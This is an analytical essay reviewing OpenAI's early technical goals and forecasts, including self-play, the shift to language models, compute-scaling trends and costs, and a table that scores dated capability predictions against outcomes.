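In June 2016, Sutskever, Brockman, Altman and Musk published four goals in *OpenAI technical goals* (OpenAI, 2016). They wanted work on these goals to produce general learning methods along the way, and said progress on one would probably help with the others.

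| Goal | What OpenAI planned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Measure progress | An evolving test of how well one agent does what its user wants, across games, robotics and language | The underlying software, Gym, became a standard research tool, but the single test never caught on |
| Build a household robot | An off-the-shelf robot that does basic housework | Researchers taught a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube, and OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021 |
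| Build a language agent | An agent that carries out complex instructions and asks when they are unclear | ChatGPT and its successors, from 2022 |
| Play many games with one agent | One agent able to solve any game in the test | OpenAI put most of its effort into a program that played only Dota 2 |

The language goal was the only one of the four that OpenAI clearly achieved, and the one the founders had the least idea how to pursue. They saw promising methods for answering questions and translating, but none for holding a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions, and they expected to need new "learning algorithms and paradigms". For games, they could point to DeepMind's results, but progress was slow. In June 2017, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI had built some baselines for learning new games rapidly but was "not where we want to be".

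OpenAI also said in the same post that its current ideas would not be enough and that it would keep testing ideas that did not fit its worldview. This sensible hedge helped the language work continue while most attention was elsewhere.

### Self-play as the path to AGI

By 2017 OpenAI's founders favoured self-play as their technical route. Sutskever called it a key path to AGI in his 12 June report to Musk, and in July he wrote that researchers would find the right algorithm by experimenting in "a competitive multiagent simulation". In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that self-play in such an environment gave OpenAI a credible path on the software side, and that Dota and AlphaGo had validated it.

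Self-play is meant to solve a practical problem with reinforcement learning. A beginner who plays only against a champion always loses and gets no useful feedback, while a champion who plays only beginners learns nothing. A program that plays a copy of itself avoids both problems because its opponent is always about equally good. Even two programs that move at random will each win about half their games, so they can learn from the start. When one improves, the other has to improve too, so the difficulty rises without anyone designing a curriculum.

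Sutskever also concluded that self-play yields "something out of nothing", because simple rules can require very complex strategies and the program discovers knowledge that no human put in. Since winning always requires outsmarting an equally clever rival, he thought intelligence would keep rising "without bound". He compared the agents to a group of children, who find one another's company challenging, and said the same would be true of a group of superintelligences. Self-play also turns compute into experience, since a laboratory that doubles its processors can play about twice as many games without collecting more human data.

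OpenAI's researchers tried to extend the idea beyond ordinary games. They trained simulated ant-shaped robots to wrestle, hoping the robots would become dexterous, and put agents into shared worlds to see if the agents would develop a language. The Dota work impressed people most. Shivon Zilis, an adviser who kept Musk informed, reported in April 2018 that the bot's rapid improvement had made some staff worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought.

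Self-play did produce superhuman players, so the theory was right about games. The trouble came from features of games that most other tasks lack.

A game's rules are enough to simulate it, so a Go program can compute the exact board after any move and play millions of games overnight. No comparable simulator exists for running a company, treating a patient or advising a client. Robotics falls in between, because engineers can simulate a hand and a cube, but a policy that works in the simulation may fail when the real hand has slightly more friction.

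The rules of a game also determine who won. If two copies of a program write competing essays, someone has to judge which is better, and a third copy acting as judge may share their mistakes. People can judge the essays instead, but then the process runs at human speed and loses most of its appeal.

The theory behind self-play is strongest for games with two sides in which one side's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, if such a game has finitely many strategies, then

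max over *x* of min over *y* of *V*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *V*(*x*, *y*),

where *x* and *y* are the two players' strategies (which may include random choices) and *V* is the first player's average score. A player who finds the best *x* is guaranteed at least that score against anybody, including opponents it has never met. In a symmetrical game this means it will not lose on average. Practice against a copy can therefore prepare a program for strangers, although simple self-play does not always find the best strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that learns to beat its latest copy may go from rock to paper to scissors and back again for ever. Tasks that require cooperation have no such guarantee. Two copies can settle on private habits that work perfectly between them and confuse everyone else, and an invented language is an extreme case. Agents that develop their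 own signals have no reason to arrive at English.

Sutskever's claim that intelligence would rise without bound is the weakest part of the argument. In noughts and crosses, two programs soon learn to play perfectly, and once every game is a draw there is no pressure to improve. Dota is far more complicated, but it still rewards only the abilities that help to win at Dota, so a bot can play for thousands of years of game time without learning about the world outside the game. For self-play to produce general intelligence, the simulated world would have to contain most of what makes the real one difficult, and nobody knew how to build such a simulation. The comparison with children is misleading because children challenge one another in a world already full of objects, adults and talk.

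Brockman's evidence was also narrower than his claim. Both of his examples were two-player contests with a clear winner, and the version of AlphaGo that played in Seoul had first learned from human games. He did mention "a small but finite number of limitations" in deep learning that kept programs from learning with as little experience as a person needs, and these limitations turned out to be significant.

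### The turn to text

OpenAI had already seen a sign of the alternative in April 2017, when its researchers trained a network to predict the next character in millions of Amazon product reviews. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although the researchers had not trained it with sentiment labels. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman counts this "sentiment neuron" among three foundational results of 2017, alongside the Dota bot and a method for training systems on human preferences, and writes that OpenAI knew it had to scale up all three.

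The emails contain little evidence that the founders saw it this way at the time. The readable parts of Sutskever's surviving reports from that summer do not mention the sentiment neuron. Brockman also left it out when he listed the ten most important recent breakthroughs for Musk in January 2018, though he included translation systems from Google and Facebook. These letters were written to a donor who liked spectacular demonstrations, so they may understate the staff's interest in language. But Altman's account is probably tidier than the history was, and he also admits that it was hard to know what to work on then.

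Alec Radford, who had led the sentiment work, and his colleagues released GPT-1 in June 2018. It learned by predicting the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). For each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training reduces its average loss:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(token *t*, given the tokens before it).

The loss at a position is about 0.69 if the model assigned the correct token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it assigned 0.01. The text itself contains the correct token, so nobody has to label the data. The researchers then trained the same network a little further on particular tasks, such as answering questions, and it did well on many of them.

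In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Dario Amodei said that GPT-1, which came out while he worked at OpenAI, convinced him of the potential of language models. He said a model that predicted text well was "halfway to everywhere", because predicting text can demand almost any ability. For example, a model must add to continue "two plus two equals", and if a story has Chuck remove an object while Mary is out of the room, the model must work out what Mary believes to continue it.

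Text supplied knowledge that the simulated worlds lacked. People had already written about hospitals, companies and physics, and a model that learned to predict their writing picked up some of that knowledge without a simulator or an opponent. The scoring rule was also the same for every subject. Amodei said in 2023 that having to design the objective slows researchers down in reinforcement learning, whereas next-word prediction is "there for you".

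Yet language came third in Altman's progress report to Musk of 17 December 2018, six months after GPT-1. Altman first described plans for a final Dota tournament, after which OpenAI would call one branch of reinforcement learning complete, and then discussed the robot hand. He gave language two sentences, saying that progress was fast and that he hoped the systems would write short stories and hold a good dialogue within a year. He may have written more about it, because OpenAI blacked out the next passage and the text after it expresses hopes for "this unsupervised learning". He also reported good progress in the multi-agent world, where agents were building simple structures and playing laser tag.

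GPT-2 followed in February 2019. Amodei later told Patel that the change from GPT-1 to GPT-2 depended heavily on the variety of the data. GPT-1 had learned from about a billion words, mostly fiction, and getting better at fiction did not help it much with other kinds of text. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The new model could do some things nobody had trained it to do, such as roughly estimating the next price in a list of house sizes and prices. OpenAI then made the models much larger, with GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022.

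Few people planned this from the start. OpenAI's language project was one of several. Its early results were better than expected, and each success justified a larger model. The 2016 goals were broad enough to include this work, but anyone who read the 2017 and 2018 plans would have expected the breakthrough to come from simulated competition.

### The "Big Blob of Compute"

Amodei may be an exception. He says he wrote an internal note at OpenAI in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" and has held the same view since. If so, he had the right general idea while OpenAI's leaders were telling Musk about self-play.

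The note grew out of Amodei's work on speech recognition at Baidu, the Chinese search company, from 2014. Simple changes, such as adding layers, adding data and training for longer, kept improving the system. He later saw the same pattern in Dota and robotics. Roose's *The Essay That Started the AI Race* quotes two passages from the note. In one, Amodei argued that intelligent behaviour comes mostly from giving a large and "minimally structured" mass of computation the right training in a rich environment. In the other, he compared this to making snowflakes, which nobody can assemble from bits of ice but which will form if someone sets up the right conditions and waits.

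Roose writes that the full note never appeared outside OpenAI, so outsiders have to rely on the quoted passages and on Amodei's memory. Several early employees told Roose that the note had changed their thinking, but Amodei declined to discuss it with him.

In 2026 he described its contents to Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He recalled that it listed about seven things that matter: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at large scale, and one or two points about keeping the calculations numerically stable. The snowflake passage matches this fairly well, covering compute, the training target, stability and the quantity of experience. It also includes the number of parameters (the model's size), which he did not list separately in 2026. It does not mention the quality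 or breadth of the data, which he later considered decisive for GPT-2. The missing pages may cover this, or he may have added it in hindsight.

The date is uncertain too. Amodei told Patel that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the note, which would date it to mid-2018. Roose places it in 2017, before GPT-1. Amodei may have been thinking of the months when Radford was still working on the model, since he dates that work to 2017 in the same interview. The date matters because the note would have been a bold extrapolation from speech and games if he wrote it before GPT-1, but a few months later he would already have seen the most important evidence.

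In the note, Amodei argued that researchers should stop relying on clever, specialised designs because simple ones with more compute and data would beat them. That prediction has mostly come true, but he did not say which simple method would win. He has said that the note was not about language models in particular and that he was also thinking of the scaled-up reinforcement learning in AlphaGo and Dota. A reader in 2017 could have used it to justify spending everything on self-play.

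The published passages also contain no numbers. OpenAI produced those in January 2020, when Jared Kaplan, Amodei and several colleagues published equations for how a language model's loss falls as the model grows. They found that ten times as much compute, used well, lowers the loss by roughly 11%. A later experiment could contradict that claim much more easily than the passage about snowflakes.

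Amodei was less certain than the story of a 2017 revelation suggests. He told Patel that in 2019 he gave scaling about a 50% chance of leading to very powerful AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he said his group recognized the scaling hypothesis in 2019 and 2020. In 2020 he still wondered whether adding reinforcement learning might be more efficient than making GPT-3 bigger. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the later interview, accepts that he has not rewritten his past views. That seems fair for the broad idea. He probably believed early on that scale mattered more than cleverness, and he became confident about language gradually, as the results came in.

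Others shared his view. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, wrote to Musk in January 2018 that compute would be necessary for AGI and might be sufficient, and that the core algorithms had barely changed since the 1990s. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published a similar argument in his March 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson".

### Reinforcement learning returns

OpenAI still used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-3 into a helpful assistant, with rewards based on which answers people preferred. Its role grew sharply in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first widely used "reasoning model". Such a model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and its developers use reinforcement learning to make that working more effective.

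In a simple version, the developers give a language model a maths problem with a known answer and let it try several times. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The developers subtract the average reward for that problem from each attempt's reward to get its score, then train the model to make the better attempts more likely. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt scores +0.75 and the others −0.25. If all four fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

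This last case explains why pretraining had to come first. A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. A network that starts from random settings would practically never produce a correct proof, so it would have no successes to learn from. Self-play avoids this difficulty in games because one player wins even when both play badly. Maths problems don't guarantee a success in this way, so the model needs knowledge gained from text instead.

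In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of reinforcement learning, with no worked examples to imitate, had raised a pretrained model's score from 15.6% to 71% on problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that Anthropic sees a similar gain each time training time doubles, across a wide range of tasks, which he considers the same pattern as in pretraining.

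On a favourable reading, OpenAI's founders chose the right method but pursued it in the wrong order. They believed that a system with enough compute could discover good strategies through trial and error, as reasoning models now do. Their 2016 plan for one agent that would practise on games, robotics and language tasks also looks less odd now, because companies, according to Patel, build practice environments in which models learn to use Excel, Slack or a web browser. DeepMind also returned to its earlier methods. In 2024 its AlphaProof system combined a language model with the learning method from its chess and Go programs and solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A proof-checking program called Lean took the place of the games' rules by checking whether each step was valid.

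On the unfavourable reading, reasoning models did not follow the path Brockman described. His credible path was self-play in a competitive world of many agents, but the usual method of training reasoning models has no opponent and no such world. People supply the problems and the tests, so the difficulty does not rise by itself, and the model gets most of its general knowledge from text. Reinforcement learning has also been most successful in mathematics and programming, the areas most like games, where a computer can check the result. Amodei told Patel that skills learned there already carry over substantially to other work, but he gave no figures and admitted slight doubts about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

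The unfavourable reading fits the 2018 plan better, because competition among agents was its central idea. The favourable reading suits Legg's older and vaguer sketch. He expected a learned model of the world and a reinforcement learning system to work together, and the laboratories eventually built something like that, using methods he did not name.

Sutton does not accept that language models are the right thing to scale, although his essay is often quoted in favour of scaling. Patel put a version of his objection to Amodei, saying that a system that learned as people do would not need billions of dollars and a specially built environment to learn how to use a spreadsheet. Amodei replied that the environments are meant to produce general ability, as the variety of text used to train GPT-2 was, and that models already learn quickly from material in their context, up to about a million tokens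 at a time. He conceded that models need far more data than a person does and said he did not fully know why. Sutskever had listed transfer and lifetime learning among the unsolved problems ten years earlier, and Brockman had told Musk that only a few such limitations remained.

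## Forecasts of computing power and its cost

In February 2016, Sutskever still considered large clusters less important than ideas, and he could not tell whether existing computers were too slow for AGI. By July 2017, he believed that hardware determined which breakthroughs were possible. He predicted that hardware would become ten times faster every year and that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. He also said OpenAI needed 5,000 GPUs instead of 600.

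### Why Sutskever changed his mind

Sutskever explained his reasoning in two reports to Musk that OpenAI later released. In June 2017 he wrote that a lab can use a cluster either to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly, and he credited big, fast experiments with 95% of progress. In the past, extra machines had only let a lab run more experiments, so a university could still compete with Google. By 2017 several groups had learned to combine hundreds of processors in a single training run, which let them run an experiment 100 times as big in about the same time. A lab without such a cluster could no longer keep up.

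In July he added that breakthroughs have consistently come from models that take 7 to 10 days to train. He argued that researchers struggle to keep the details in their heads and improve the design if training takes longer, and use a bigger model if it takes less time. He concluded that hardware speed limits the size of model researchers can explore, and that faster machines make new discoveries possible. He compared AI to physics, where cleverness cannot make up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

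Sutskever still thought that several ideas were missing, including how to build curious systems and how to train systems to find underlying causes. He expected researchers to find the answers once the right experiments took only a week or so to run. That expectation is the weakest step in the argument. Neural networks succeeded after waiting decades for fast enough machines, but they are only one case, and other fields of AI had different problems. Japan's Fifth Generation engineers reached the lower end of their speed target, but their machines still could not hold a conversation.

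### How long breakthroughs take to train

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, has published training times for notable models from 2010 onward. Sutskever's claim fits his own work quite well, since AlexNet trained for 5.5 days and his 2014 translation system for 10, but it fits the rest of the field less well. Of the 45 listed models from before his July email, 29 trained for less than a week, 5 for 7 to 10 days and 11 for longer. Many of these were not breakthroughs, so the count is not a strict test. But among those that were, AlphaGo trained for 29 days, and the transformer, which Google researchers had published a month before the email, trained for 3.5.

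Training runs later became much longer. GPT-3 took 15 days, GPT-4 took 95, and xAI's 2025 model Grok 3 took 90. OpenAI had already broken the rule with OpenAI Five, its program for the full five-a-side version of Dota, which trained for 296 days. The engineers changed the program during training and continued from the partly trained version, so they did not have to wait ten months to learn whether a change had worked.

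Sutskever's point about psychology may still hold for experiments. Developers now test ideas on small models, use equations like Kaplan's to predict how a larger one will perform, and then commit to one long run. But those final runs have lasted longer than ten days, which gave the laboratories compute that he did not account for. A cluster does nine times as much calculation in 90 days as in ten.

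There may be an economic ceiling instead. Epoch AI estimates that training methods become about 3 times as efficient each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance for their price. A developer who starts later can use the better methods and chips. If a run of *d* years has to finish by a fixed date, the result is proportional to

*d* · e^(−*gd*), where *g* = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4.

This is largest when *d* = 1/*g*, or about 0.71 years (8.6 months), which matches Epoch AI's central estimate for the longest worthwhile run. Epoch AI expects the largest language models to reach that limit around 2027. That seems early, because the biggest models with known training times, from GPT-4 in 2023 to Grok 3 in 2025, each trained for roughly three months.

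### Ten times faster each year

Sutskever saw good reason to believe that deep learning hardware would speed up tenfold each year for the next four to five years, for a total speedup of 10,000 to 100,000 times. He expected the gain to come from chips that companies were designing to run a neural network's many small calculations at the same time, rather than from smaller transistors or faster clock speeds.

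No chip came close to that rate. Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of 2017, the V100, could perform about 125 trillion operations per second in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. The H100 of 2022 could perform nearly 1,000 trillion, about eight times as many, but it also cost more than its predecessor, the A100. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2022 one H100 had the computing power of about 3.2 A100s, and that an H100 cost $25,000 and an A100 $12,000.

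Training compute grew much faster than chip speed because companies bought more chips and ran them for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that the computing power used for frontier training grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Epoch AI estimates that the total compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six.

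| Measure | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever's forecast | 10 times | 100,000 times |
| Speed of Nvidia's leading chip, 2017–2022 | 1.5 times | 8 times |
| Chip performance per dollar (Epoch AI) | 1.35 times | 4.5 times |
| Computing power used for frontier training (Epoch AI) | 2.4 times | 80 times |
| Total compute of frontier language models (Epoch AI) | 5 times | 3,100 times |

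(The 2.4-fold growth in computing power and Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4-fold growth in training time multiply to about 3.4, not 5, so the separate estimates agree only roughly.)

Sutskever's claim about "hardware" most naturally refers to chips, and for chips it was wrong by a factor of more than 10,000 after five years. It was much more accurate for the largest training runs. The biggest run on Epoch AI's list before July 2017 was the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which used 1.9 × 10²¹ operations. GPT-4 used about 10,000 times as much in March 2023, and Grok 3 used more than 100,000 times as much in February 2025. These increases took 5.7 and 7.6 years instead of the forecast four and five, so the lateness ratios are 1.4 and 1.5.

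The two readings imply very different budgets. Faster chips at the same price would have given OpenAI the additional compute at almost no extra cost, but it had to buy more chips.

### "AI and compute"

Ten months after Sutskever's email, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every two years, the usual version of Moore's law, would have given only a 7-fold increase. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing about 11.5-fold a year, which OpenAI rounded to ten.

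Unlike Sutskever, the post attributed the growth mainly to researchers, who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Better chips had also helped. Most large experiments in 2012–2014 used one to eight GPUs, each rated at 1 to 2 trillion operations per second. In 2014–2016 they used 10 to 100, each rated at 5 to 10 trillion.

OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years, and that it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop in the short term. It estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million to buy, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so "absolute limits remain far away". The limits were closer than this comparison suggests, because if compute grows tenfold a year and computing power per dollar grows 1.35 times a year, the cost of the hardware rises about 7.4 times a year. At that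 rate, the cost would grow from $5 million in 2018 to $1 trillion in about six years.

The 3.4-month doubling trend ended almost immediately. By OpenAI's count, AlphaGo Zero took roughly 1.5 × 10²³ operations to train in 2017. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ in 2020, about twice as many, when the trend implied almost 600 times as many. OpenAI had worded its forecast too cautiously for it to be plainly wrong, but anyone who planned around the trend would have greatly overestimated how much computing power later models used.

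The measurement is also in doubt. Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaGo Zero took 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/230 of the figure implied by OpenAI's total, although OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three. The most likely explanation is that Epoch AI counts only the calculations that adjusted the network, while OpenAI also counts the millions of games the program played against itself to produce its training data. OpenAI's count seems better for judging how much hardware a laboratory needs. With Epoch AI's figure, compute doubled every 5.8 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero.

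The 2022 paper "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" used many more models than OpenAI's analysis and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010. One of its appendices became a separate post, "Compute Trends", because readers kept asking how the results differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI also added systems from 1959 to 2012 to its own post. The compute used by those systems had doubled only about every two years, and AI winters had little visible effect on that growth.

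An appendix to the 2018 post also weakens Sutskever's argument that hardware limits discovery. In it, OpenAI listed important results that had needed only modest compute, including the transformer, generative adversarial networks (a method for producing realistic images) and Adam, which most researchers use to adjust a network's weights. The transformer came five years after AlexNet and needed about 15 times as much compute. Researchers could have found it on much smaller machines than Sutskever was asking for, though they needed big ones to learn how valuable it was.

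### How much compute is enough

One of Legg's best forecasts was about hardware. In 2009 he plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers on LINPACK, a test in which a machine solves a large set of equations using high-precision arithmetic. He predicted that the record would reach about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020, and noted that IBM was already discussing how to build such a machine.

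The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku reached 4.4 × 10¹⁷ in November 2020, a little under half his figure. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed 10¹⁸ in May 2022. If "by 2020" means by the end of that year, Frontier reached his figure 17 months late, a lateness ratio of only 1.1.

AI training reached the same speed at about the same time. Dividing each model's compute by its training time gives an average of 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second for GPT-3 and 2.6 × 10¹⁸ for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. These operations are low-precision and easier than the ones LINPACK measures, so the speeds are not directly comparable.

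Legg also expected computers to reach 10²⁰ operations per second before 2030, even if growth slowed. The LINPACK record was about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ at the end of 2025 and had grown only about fourfold in five years, so it will probably not reach 10²⁰ by then. AI training will probably exceed that rate before 2030, since Grok 3's training already averaged about 4.5 × 10¹⁹.

Legg concluded from his graph that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle to AGI, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Karpathy took nearly the opposite view, that compute might even be sufficient. In his January 2018 email to Musk, printed in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he argued that rivals can copy a published algorithm almost immediately, and that algorithms without scale are "inert".

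The laboratories have behaved as if Karpathy were right, and larger runs have repeatedly produced better models. However, he understated how much the algorithms would improve. At Epoch AI's central estimates, over eight years, better methods would reduce the compute needed for a given result more than 6,000-fold, while better chips would make each operation only 11 times cheaper. Some of those methods may work only at large scale, which would partly support his point. Legg's claim may also still be true, because nobody knows how little compute an AGI would need with ideal algorithms.

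### More processors and special chips

Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's AI laboratory 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600, and even 5,000 would have been far fewer than either. He put the cost of expanding to 5,000 at no more than $12 million, or about $2,700 for each additional GPU, plus $5 million to $6 million for a year's running costs. Brockman met Musk the next day and reported his answer on the GPUs as "do what we need to do".

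The request for 5,000 GPUs had no date beyond "ASAP", so it is hard to score. In mid-2018 OpenAI was training its five-a-side Dota program on 256 GPUs and 128,000 ordinary processor cores. In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built OpenAI a machine with 10,000 GPUs.

Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* estimates that OpenAI's data centres held the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If each of the 600 GPUs of 2017 was equivalent to a fiftieth of an H100 (a rough guess), OpenAI's total computing power grew about 140,000 times in eight and a half years, or fourfold a year. Recent growth is only slightly slower. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* puts OpenAI's capacity at 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and a projected 1.9 in 2025.

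Sutskever's plan also depended on chips that OpenAI's rivals would not have. He told Musk that someone had promised to build a four-chip card within two years, and that enough of these cards could put OpenAI almost level with Google. He thought the design from Cerebras, a Californian start-up, was far better, and he wanted exclusive access to it. The founders considered a merger with Cerebras. Brockman's plan of January 2018 also called for custom chips and a very large data centre within three years. In March 2018 Zilis reported that Cerebras expected to have a chip ready for testing in August.

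Cerebras unveiled a working chip, the size of a dinner plate, in August 2019. But OpenAI never had exclusive use of it, and trained GPT-3 and GPT-4 on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centres. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it was designing its own chip with Broadcom, and in January 2026 it agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing from Cerebras. Brockman got his data centre within three years, though Microsoft owned it, but the custom hardware came much too late for his plan.

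### The $10 billion estimate

Sutskever wrote that OpenAI had "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". He did not show the calculation, but the figure makes most sense alongside his forecast for chips. If hardware had become 100,000 times faster at the same price, $10 billion in 2022 would have bought as much computing power as $1 quadrillion in 2017. With the improvement Epoch AI measured, $10 billion in 2022 bought about as much as $45 billion in 2017.

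Laboratories now spend far more than $10 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $6 billion on compute in 2024. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion in 2025 and close to $9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may spend $750 billion on computing costs as IPO plans advance* (2026). Epoch AI also estimates a capital cost of $35 billion for a single data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

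Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI expected in July 2026 to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure by the end of 2030. In February it had given investors a figure of about $600 billion, which may have covered fewer kinds of spending. Anthropic's prospectus lists commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

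None of these totals measures quite what Sutskever estimated. They include the cost of answering customers' questions, and much of the money goes on rent and electricity. Whether his estimate was wrong depends on what the $10 billion had to cover:

- If it covers all the hardware a laboratory uses on the way to AGI, the estimate is wrong unless AGI arrived before the spending passed $10 billion. Someone who thinks GPT-4 was an AGI could still defend it.
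- If it covers only the machine that trains the first AGI, the question is open. xAI trained Grok 3 on 100,000 to 200,000 H100s, which would cost $2.5 billion to $5 billion at Epoch AI's price.
- If it means that someone will eventually be able to build AGI for that sum, almost nothing could refute it. Chips and methods keep improving, so a system that costs $100 billion at first may cost less than $10 billion a few years later.

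The word "ultimately" supports the last reading, but Sutskever was telling a donor how much money OpenAI would need, which supports the first. The figure was much too low as a budget. It cannot be judged as a claim about AGI until people agree on a test and a system passes it. The definition in OpenAI's draft charter could serve as the test, but checking the figure would also require knowing the cost of the hardware behind the first system to meet that definition.

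## Dated capability milestones, scored one by one

Most of OpenAI's capability forecasts are easier to check than its $10 billion estimate, because they name a task and usually a date. The table lists 15 of them, made between June 2017 and December 2018. Sutskever made the 2017 claims in his reports to Musk. Altman made the 2018 claims, except for the August Dota target, which OpenAI published. Nobody specified at the time how to judge whether a claim had come true, so the table uses a fairly moderate reading of each one. It dates each result to the day it was announced.

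| Claim | Made | Due | Criterion | Outcome | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand does one of three tricks | 12 Jun 2017 | 12 Dec 2017 | Solves a Rubik's cube | 15 Oct 2019 | 4.7 | Late |
| Adversarial examples "completely" solved | 12 Jul 2017 | 31 Aug 2017 | Known attacks stop working | Attacks still work | Above 67 | Wrong |
| Robotics "completely solved" | 12 Jul 2017 | 12 Jul 2020 | Robots do ordinary manual work in unfamiliar places | Not reached | Above 3 | Wrong |
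| AI proves a long-standing theorem | 12 Jul 2017 | 12 Jul 2020 | A system that learns settles a decades-old question | January 2026 | 2.8 | Late |
| AIs win programming contests consistently | 12 Jul 2017 | 12 Jul 2020 | Beats every human team at a leading contest | September 2025 | At least 2.7 | Late |
| Convincing chatbots | 12 Jul 2017 | 12 Jul 2020 | The public can talk to one about almost anything | ChatGPT, 30 Nov 2022 | 1.8 | Late |
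| No chatbot passes the Turing test | 12 Jul 2017 | 12 Jul 2020 | No pass in a controlled study | None by then | – | Correct |
| Physical robot hand solves the cube | 20 Jul 2017 | 30 Sep 2017 | One full solve | 15 Oct 2019 | 11.3 | Late |
| AI beats *Montezuma's Revenge* "shortly" | 23 Apr 2018 | None | Outscores the average person | October 2018 | – | Cannot be decided |
| AI beats a top Dota team | 25 Jun 2018 | 31 Aug 2018 | Wins a match | 13 Apr 2019 | 4.4 | Late |
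| Unrestricted Dota tournament | 17 Dec 2018 | 31 Mar 2019 | All characters allowed, open to professional teams | Never held | – | Wrong |
| Robot hand demonstrations | 17 Dec 2018 | 31 Mar 2019 | Solves the cube | 15 Oct 2019 | 2.9 | Late |
| AI writes short stories | 17 Dec 2018 | 31 Dec 2019 | A coherent story within several tries | GPT-2, 14 Feb 2019 | 0.2 | On time |
| A good dialogue bot | 17 Dec 2018 | 31 Dec 2019 | Same as for convincing chatbots | ChatGPT, 30 Nov 2022 | 3.8 | Late |
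| Image classifiers never make mistakes a person wouldn't | 17 Dec 2018 | None | No such mistakes | They still make them | – | Cannot be decided |

Only two of the 15 statements proved correct by their deadlines, and one of those predicted that something would not happen. Eight came true late. Some were aims or hopes, so a missed deadline does not always mean that the speaker had expected to meet it.

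### The three-year list of July 2017

Sutskever was surely thinking of neural networks when he made his prediction about a theorem. Taken literally, the prediction had already come true, since a program proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, but that program applied fixed rules and learned nothing.

Systems that learn took much longer. In May 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs, found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work. This was a new construction, but Sutskever had asked for a proof. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, settled Erdős problem 728, a 1975 question about factorials. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that the AI tools had done this more or less on their own, after some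 feedback on a first attempt. He also noted that similar results already existed and that others had needed to reconstruct what the question meant.

The Erdős problem was old, but few people had worked on it. If the prediction required a famous conjecture, the milestone date would be later and the ratio would be above 2.8.

Programming contests give a clearer result because a computer judges the answers. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode ranked around the middle of the entrants in online contests. In July 2025, an OpenAI system finished second at a ten-hour contest in Tokyo, behind the programmer Przemysław Dębiak. In August, OpenAI's entry would have placed sixth among the human contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics. In September, its models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, the main contest for university teams, while the best human team solved 11 and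 Google's system solved ten. OpenAI's models ran separately from the student teams and had no official rank, but they would have come first. Sutskever had written "consistently", which requires more than one win, so 2.7 is a minimum.

Whether Sutskever's prediction about chatbots came true on time depends heavily on what "convincing" means. In January 2020 Google described Meena, a chatbot that scored 79% on a measure of how sensible and specific its replies were, compared with 86% for people. On a generous reading, that could count as convincing and the prediction as on time, with a ratio of 0.8. But Google did not let the public use Meena. *Timeline of OpenAI*, a wiki chronology, treats the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the point when conversational AI reached a mass audience, which is probably closer to what he meant.

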